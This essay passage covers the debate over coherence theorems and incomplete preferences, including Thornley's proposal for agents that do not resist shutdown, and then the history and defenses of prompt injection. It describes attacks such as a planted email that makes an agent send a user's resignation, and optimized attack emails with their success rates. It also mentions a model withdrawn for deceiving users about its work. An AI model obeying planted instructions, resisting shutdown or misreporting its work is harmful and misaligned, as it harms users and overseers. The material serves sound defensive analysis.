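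One reader pointed out that an agent following the rule might give up a safe option for a gamble, lose, and then refuse a decent consolation prize because it was slightly worse than the safe option. Thornley agreed and limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since turning down the earlier option.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argued in a 2022 book that incomplete preferences are irrational. Part of his case was that options no longer available should not affect whether a present choice is rational. Thornley replied that the AI argument needs a different premise, because it is a prediction about what machines will do. A machine can easily keep a record of the options it has given up.

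### The replies

Thornley's post got a quick and partly hostile response. One commenter fairly objected to the title, since the theorems exist and are clearly relevant to coherence. He compared it to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because Arrow's assumptions might not hold. Thornley answered that people could use the label however they liked, but the argument's first step would still be false. If "coherence theorem" means only that agents satisfying certain axioms have certain properties, the first step becomes true but the conclusion no longer follows.

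Another critic tried to supply the missing theorem by arguing that the trader's trick would force agents to have complete preferences, and that the complete class theorem would then show that they maximize utility. This fails because the trick doesn't work on an agent that follows Thornley's rule. The critic then compared such agents to rocks, which also can't be exploited because they have no preferences, and asked for an example of a powerful agent that was neither dominated nor a utility maximizer. Thornley described an agent "as powerful and future-steering as you like" with one preferential gap. That example is enough to refute a claim about every agent, but he didn't describe a useful machine in any detail.

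Other readers suggested reasons an AI might have incomplete preferences. It might copy human values, which are probably incomplete, or need too much computation to work out a preference between every pair of options. It might also be trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations.

The best replies stopped relying on the theorem and argued instead that agents tend to become more like utility maximizers. As an agent that follows Thornley's rule turns down more options, it looks more and more like an agent with complete preferences. Thornley accepted that after a wide enough variety of decisions it must act as if its preferences were complete, though this might take a very long time or never happen. He also became less sure that advanced AI systems would know in advance what trades they would face, and granted that without this knowledge there might be good reason to expect transitive preferences.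 He said it "could well be right" that people trying to build the most powerful agent they can will end up with something close to a utility maximizer.

So a pressure toward coherence may well exist. Its strength depends on how developers train AI systems and what those systems encounter, and the theorems cover neither.

The distinction could also be useful for safety. In *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024), Thornley proposed building agents with a preferential gap between being shut down earlier and being shut down later. Indifference would not be enough, because a tiny extra reward for staying on would make the agent prefer it, just as an extra dollar settles a choice between two equal sums of money. An agent with a gap would not resist shutdown for a small gain. If the coherence argument had been sound, researchers could have dismissed this proposal in advance,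 because any advanced agent would lose its gaps. Whether developers can train such preferences into a capable system and keep them there is a separate question.

### Who could have looked it up

Any economist who worked on decision theory could have corrected the first step. Robert Aumann had questioned the completeness axiom in 1962 and developed a theory of utility without it. Ruth Chang had described the trading trick in 1997. But people in these fields had little reason to read posts about AI risk.

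Several people in AI safety came close to this objection. Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that coherence arguments don't imply goal-directed behavior, since one can describe almost any behavior as maximizing some utility function. Katja Grace noted in 2021 that the situations in which an agent would lose out may never arise. John Wentworth had modeled agents with incomplete preferences as committees whose members must agree to any trade. Under his rule, the agent trades only for something it strictly prefers. This stops the trader's trick, but it can also make the agent refuse a swap that would have led to something better.

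Shah and Grace both accepted the first step but disputed what followed from it. Thornley lists their posts among fourteen texts that contain the error.

### Why the corrections took so long

About sixteen years passed between Block's review and the revival of neural networks, and the claim about coherence theorems lasted roughly as long. To refute the gloomy view of multilayer networks, somebody had to make them work. The coherence claim was easier to refute because, as Thornley remarked, somebody only had to look up the theorems.

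The evidence of secondhand citation is clearest in the coherence case. Omohundro said he had derived the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms, but he overlooked completeness. For one step he relied on a 1987 paper by Green, which assumed every axiom except the one it was defending and claimed to give that one "only a qualified bolstering". Later writers mentioned "coherence theorems", often without naming one that a reader could check. The XOR story about "Perceptrons" shows that people still repeat a simplified version of the book, but it doesn't show that the researchers who left the field in the 1960s had misread anything.

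Trust in the source may help explain why readers overlooked the objections in both cases, but this is harder to establish. Minsky helped to found AI as a field and won the Turing Award in the year the book appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularize the coherence argument, wrote that many theorems pointed to the same structure, and that people would have to do exercises to understand it as he did. A reader with doubts might have concluded that they didn't yet understand the argument. In experiments, an author's reputation affects reviewers, but nobody has tested how readers would have judged these two texts under other authors' names. Block also had a reputation, but it did not get his objection much attention.

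Some readers welcomed the conclusions. Symbolic AI benefited from the belief that it had no rival, and in 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon counted the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their approach. The coherence argument supported the view, already held by many people in AI safety, that advanced AI would be dangerous by default. But the appeal of the conclusions can't be the whole explanation, because Shah repeated the false step while arguing against the conclusion. People check an argument less carefully when they like its conclusion, and they may also leave a premise unchecked when they think they can rebut the argument without disputing it.

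"Perceptrons" is the best-documented case in which researchers had no reward for making a correction. Widrow had a successful line of work elsewhere, the Stanford Research Institute group had joined the winning side, and Rosenblatt had no money to build what he was defending. Most of this evidence comes from interviews around 1989, after neural networks had revived. By then, people who had given up on them had reason to remember the book as irrelevant and their own departure as sensible.

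There is hardly any direct evidence about how incentives affected whether people checked the coherence theorems they cited, since nobody seems to have asked them. The one clue is that Thornley wrote his post during a Center for AI Safety fellowship for philosophers, which gave someone trained in decision theory the time to read these arguments closely and a reason to publish what he found.

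## A warning that was accepted: prompt injection

About sixteen years passed between Block's objection to the gloomy reading of "Perceptrons" and the revival of neural networks. A warning about prompt injection in language models gained acceptance much faster. It began with blog posts in September 2022, and a little over three years later a British security agency and OpenAI both endorsed something close to it.

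Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody plants instructions in material that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page. The model may then follow those instructions as if its user had given them. People came to accept the warning that nobody may ever be able to rule this out completely.

### One stream of text

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, a short piece of text. When a company uses a model to screen job applications, its software joins the company's instructions and an applicant's CV into a single text. An applicant could hide a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve the application. Nothing in the model's design marks that sentence as material to judge rather than an instruction to follow.

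Databases once had a similar problem. Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL, and some built each query by inserting a visitor's text into a command. A visitor who typed part of a command could make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text only as a value for the blank, so it handles a command typed into the surname field as a surname.

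A language model has no such blank. Developers can label the parts of a prompt and train the model to follow the labels, but the labels are more tokens in the same stream, and following them is a learned behavior. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, keeps a running record of the subject, *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (Willison, 2026). It describes experiments by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on how models identify where a text comes from. The models relied more on the text's style than on its label. Rewording the attacks in a different style, with hardly any change in meaning, cut their average success rate from 61% to 10%.

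This argument relies on how current models are designed and is not a theorem. These models have no enforced boundary between instructions and the text they are given to work on, so whether a model obeys a passage depends on learned judgment. Nobody can test that judgment on every possible text, so nobody can guarantee it. A future design might have a real boundary, and a model without one might still learn to make very few mistakes. "Impossible" here is closest to meaning that someone sees no way to do it, but the claim comes with a reason that other people can examine.

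### From a blog to a government agency

In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other attacks, but "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" He argued that however many tests he ran, someone might still think of a phrasing he had not predicted, and that developers would have to start again with each new version of a model.

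The next day, Willison (2022), in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*, rejected the popular idea of using a second model to detect attacks. He argued that a defense that works 99% of the time is no good because attackers will look for the other 1%. He would trust only an enforced separation between instructions and input, which he suspected was very hard to build, since AI companies would otherwise have done it already. He allowed that someone might find a solution as soon as tomorrow. If no one did, he wrote, "We may just have to learn to live with it." He ended by saying he hoped he was wrong.

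Companies kept building products that read strangers' text, though they knew about the danger. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* mentions two early attacks, one that uncovered the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and another that stole secrets through GitHub's coding assistant. OpenAI released an early web-browsing agent in January 2025, and its *Operator System Card* listed prompt injection among the risks and described the confirmation prompts and monitoring meant to reduce them. When the company released ChatGPT agent that July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told users not to rely on it too heavily for tasks involving sensitive data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*.

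In October 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. Willison (2025) complained in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* that the launch post had given few details about prompt injection, though OpenAI's head of security soon discussed it at length. Fortune (2025) reported that several researchers had manipulated the agent with a few hidden words, and that Brave, a rival browser company, considered all AI browsers vulnerable.

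On December 8, 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, an NCSC technical director whose surname the agency does not disclose, wrote that it is "very possible that prompt injection attacks may never be totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be. In his summary he called this "a good chance". Between those two statements he argued, without that qualification, that "the risk can't be mitigated", but he must have meant that nobody can remove it, because he went on to list ways of reducing it.

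He called a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its special privileges for someone who lacks them. He thought the confusion had no cure, so he advised developers to limit the damage a confused model could do. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he added, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

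Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. OpenAI called firm guarantees "challenging", which is weaker than calling them impossible, and said it was "optimistic" about continuing to reduce the risk. It also published an attack that its own testing had found. A user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

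### Giving a deceived model less power

David C's argument is about the model, so engineers can still change the software around it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. All six prevent untrusted text from triggering a harmful action after the agent reads it. For example, a user might ask an assistant to email today's schedule to her boss. If the assistant commits to a plan before opening the calendar, a malicious calendar entry can change the email's contents but cannot add a recipient or a further step.

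CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, uses two models. One writes a short program from the user's request and never sees untrusted text. The other reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so it cannot send, buy or delete anything. Ordinary software runs the program and passes values from step to step. This separates instructions from data much as a parameterized query does, except that the separation is in the system around the model.

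In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested the design on teams of agents that give each other tasks. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each setup.

| Model | Attacks that succeed with no isolation | With CaMeL in each agent | With CaMeL also between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
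| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The attacks in the middle column succeeded because one agent put text it had collected into its request to another agent, which treated the whole request as an order. A team of agents can therefore be insecure even if each agent is secure on its own. Sending orders and data through separate channels stopped these attacks. But most of the improvement was in older models, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might not keep its perfect score against attackers who adapt.

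Isolation also made the agents less useful. On a separate set of professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Extending CaMeL to messages between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because an agent had to commit to a plan before it saw information that would have changed it. CaMeL is also expensive to run. On a typical task, it used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper that compares defenses. These figures were measured on GPT-4o, an older model.

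Dongol (2026) supports the optimistic side with a theorem in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. The paper compares an agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if it leaks only what the twin would also leak. An assistant whose job is to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting may therefore send the calendar, but not a password reset code. Dongol proved, and checked by computer, that an agent is secure in this sense if it permanently loses every tool an attacker could misuse as soon as it first reads untrusted text.

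The proof assumes that each successful injection causes a single action and that the attacker learns nothing from the timing of messages. It covers leaks but not other kinds of harm, and it excludes agents that choose every step as they go. As Dongol points out, an agent that can do nothing also passes. An assistant that must reply to an email after reading it would lose the ability to reply.

### When the attack is a lie

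Separating orders from material does not help if the material contains a lie that affects what the assistant should do. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The statement about approval is not an order, but if it is true, the assistant should act on it. An assistant that ignores all such statements will therefore turn down honest requests.

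They prove a short theorem about this problem. Suppose that an honest request and a fraudulent one look identical to the agent after every check it can make. It must then grant both with the same probability, $p$. It makes a mistake with probability $p$ when the request is fraudulent and $1-p$ when it is honest. Since

$$p + (1-p) = 1,$$

at least one of these probabilities is 50% or more.

The theorem is correct, but it applies only where two such requests exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it does not prove such requests exist in every deployment, and that a reliable check, such as asking the head of department, would tell the two apart. They go further in their abstract and claim that an attacker "can always construct a context" in which a forbidden action looks legitimate. They support this claim only with an informal argument that attackers can invent endless situations and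 each check covers only some of them.

The theorem would apply equally to human clerks, yet offices still pay refunds. It also leaves out how common fraud is and what each mistake costs. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent and the agent cannot tell which, refusing them all blocks 999 honest requests to stop one fraud. That is worthwhile only if a fraud costs more than 999 times as much as a wrongful refusal. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares agents to customer service staff. Employers expect customers to sometimes deceive staff, so they cap the refunds staff can give.

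Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also ran experiments in which one model wrote and revised emails to make an assistant send a message its user had not authorized. The revised emails worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised ones. A test with a fixed list of attacks can therefore badly understate the danger. The best emails also worked on three other models, between 63% and 93% of the time. However, the assistant had instructions not to ask the user before sending, which removed the most obvious check.

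### Where things stood in late 2026

By the summer of 2026 simple attacks on the best models usually failed. Willison reports that people tried 6,000 times to extract a secret by email from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and never succeeded. Anthropic commissioned a test of its coding agent's "auto mode", in which a second model reviews each action, and all 720 attacks failed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few attacks succeeded when they came directly through chat, but more did when they came through tools and outside content.

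If those 6,000 emails were a random sample of all attacks, they would give 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 2,000 succeeds. A criminal who sent a million could still succeed up to 500 times. Real attackers also succeed more often than a random sample would suggest, because they reuse whatever works. Within weeks of the auto mode results, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. A reader pointed out that this was not strictly prompt injection, since the agent never obeyed a planted instruction, but the agent did run hostile code.

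Other products fared worse. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traced all four to the same flaw. At a security conference in August, the company Zenity Labs showed that an email could make browser agents leak files or take over accounts (*Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере*, Antipov, 2026, on a Russian security site). Criminals were developing their own tools, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Attacks had become harder, but nobody had found a fix that covered all of them, so the warning of 2022 still held.

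### Why people accepted it

Willison noted that anyone could construct a prompt injection attack just by typing English, so a doubter could check the mechanism in minutes without trusting his reputation. Landry, by contrast, asked readers to spend months learning his terms.

The failures were also public and kept happening. Each time a company fixed one, researchers found another in a different product, as we would expect if the argument is right. If these had been ordinary bugs, they should have become rarer as developers gained experience, the way SQL injection eventually did.

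The warning was modest. Willison said he knew of no reliable fix, the NCSC said the problem "may never" be fully fixed, and OpenAI called a full fix "unlikely". A partial defense does not refute a claim like that, so companies could report progress and agree with the warning in the same post. They could not do this with Yampolskiy's claim that no safe design exists.

Accepting the warning also gave people something useful to do. A security team that stops looking for a perfect filter can remove permissions, add approval steps and keep logs. OpenAI could endorse the warning without withdrawing a product. Agreeing was therefore easy, and that may have contributed as much to the warning's acceptance as the quality of the argument did. Nobody can tell from this one case how OpenAI would have judged an equally good argument that required it to stop selling agents.

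### Agreeing and acting

Nine months after its admission, OpenAI launched Dots, a personal agent that works through its user's accounts. In a journalist's test, Dots turned down a radio invitation and answered a bookkeeper's questions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). On December 2, 2026, the company made Dots available on a cheaper subscription. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that Dots can now sign in to websites with stored passwords, and that US subscribers can make purchases in ChatGPT after approving them. Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free. Meta plans to pay for it by taking a cut of transactions, so the company will earn more if people let their agents buy more.

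In December 2025 OpenAI advised Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, and not to give it broad orders such as dealing with everything in their inbox. But a personal agent is useful largely because it logs in and takes broad orders. The NCSC post recommends a stricter rule, that a model reading a stranger's text should have no more power than the stranger. Under that rule, an agent that had read an email from outside could not then pay a bill. The Record notes that even the rule's author thought it would "massively limit" what agents can do.

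One way to tell whether a company has acted on a claim is to ask what it would do differently if it thought the claim was false. By this test, OpenAI has acted to some extent. It asks users to approve purchases, and in June 2026 it released Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts the connections an attacker could use to steal data. Both measures make sense if the agent will sometimes be deceived. But the company's head of security said that Lockdown Mode is "not meant for everyone", and Willison inferred that the default settings do not fully protect against a determined attacker.

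Any effect on the timing of the launch is harder to find. When Ortiz asked why Dots had started with the most expensive subscription, Altman answered that it needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help everyone learn how people use it. OpenAI attributed the December expansion to better efficiency. The company does hold products back for some safety reasons. In September it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about its work. A later version can correct a fault like that, but waiting for a complete fix to prompt injection might mean waiting forever.

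Releasing an agent with a known weakness can be reasonable, just as people use email despite scams. Whether it is reasonable depends on how much damage a successful attack can do and who bears it. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love such an assistant but would not give Muse or Dots access to his email or bank details. He thinks companies rushed them to market.

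Approval steps may also protect users less than they seem to. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that kept asking for permission. One request was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Purchases may get more attention than computer commands, but a person who approves dozens of small requests a day is likely to stop reading them.

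Action was slow even for SQL injection, which has a complete fix. David C writes that people first described the attack in the 1990s but that it peaked around 2010, because most websites had not protected themselves. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches at companies including Sony Pictures and LinkedIn. He warns that prompt injection may lead to a similar wave if developers build language models into most applications without planning for the attack.
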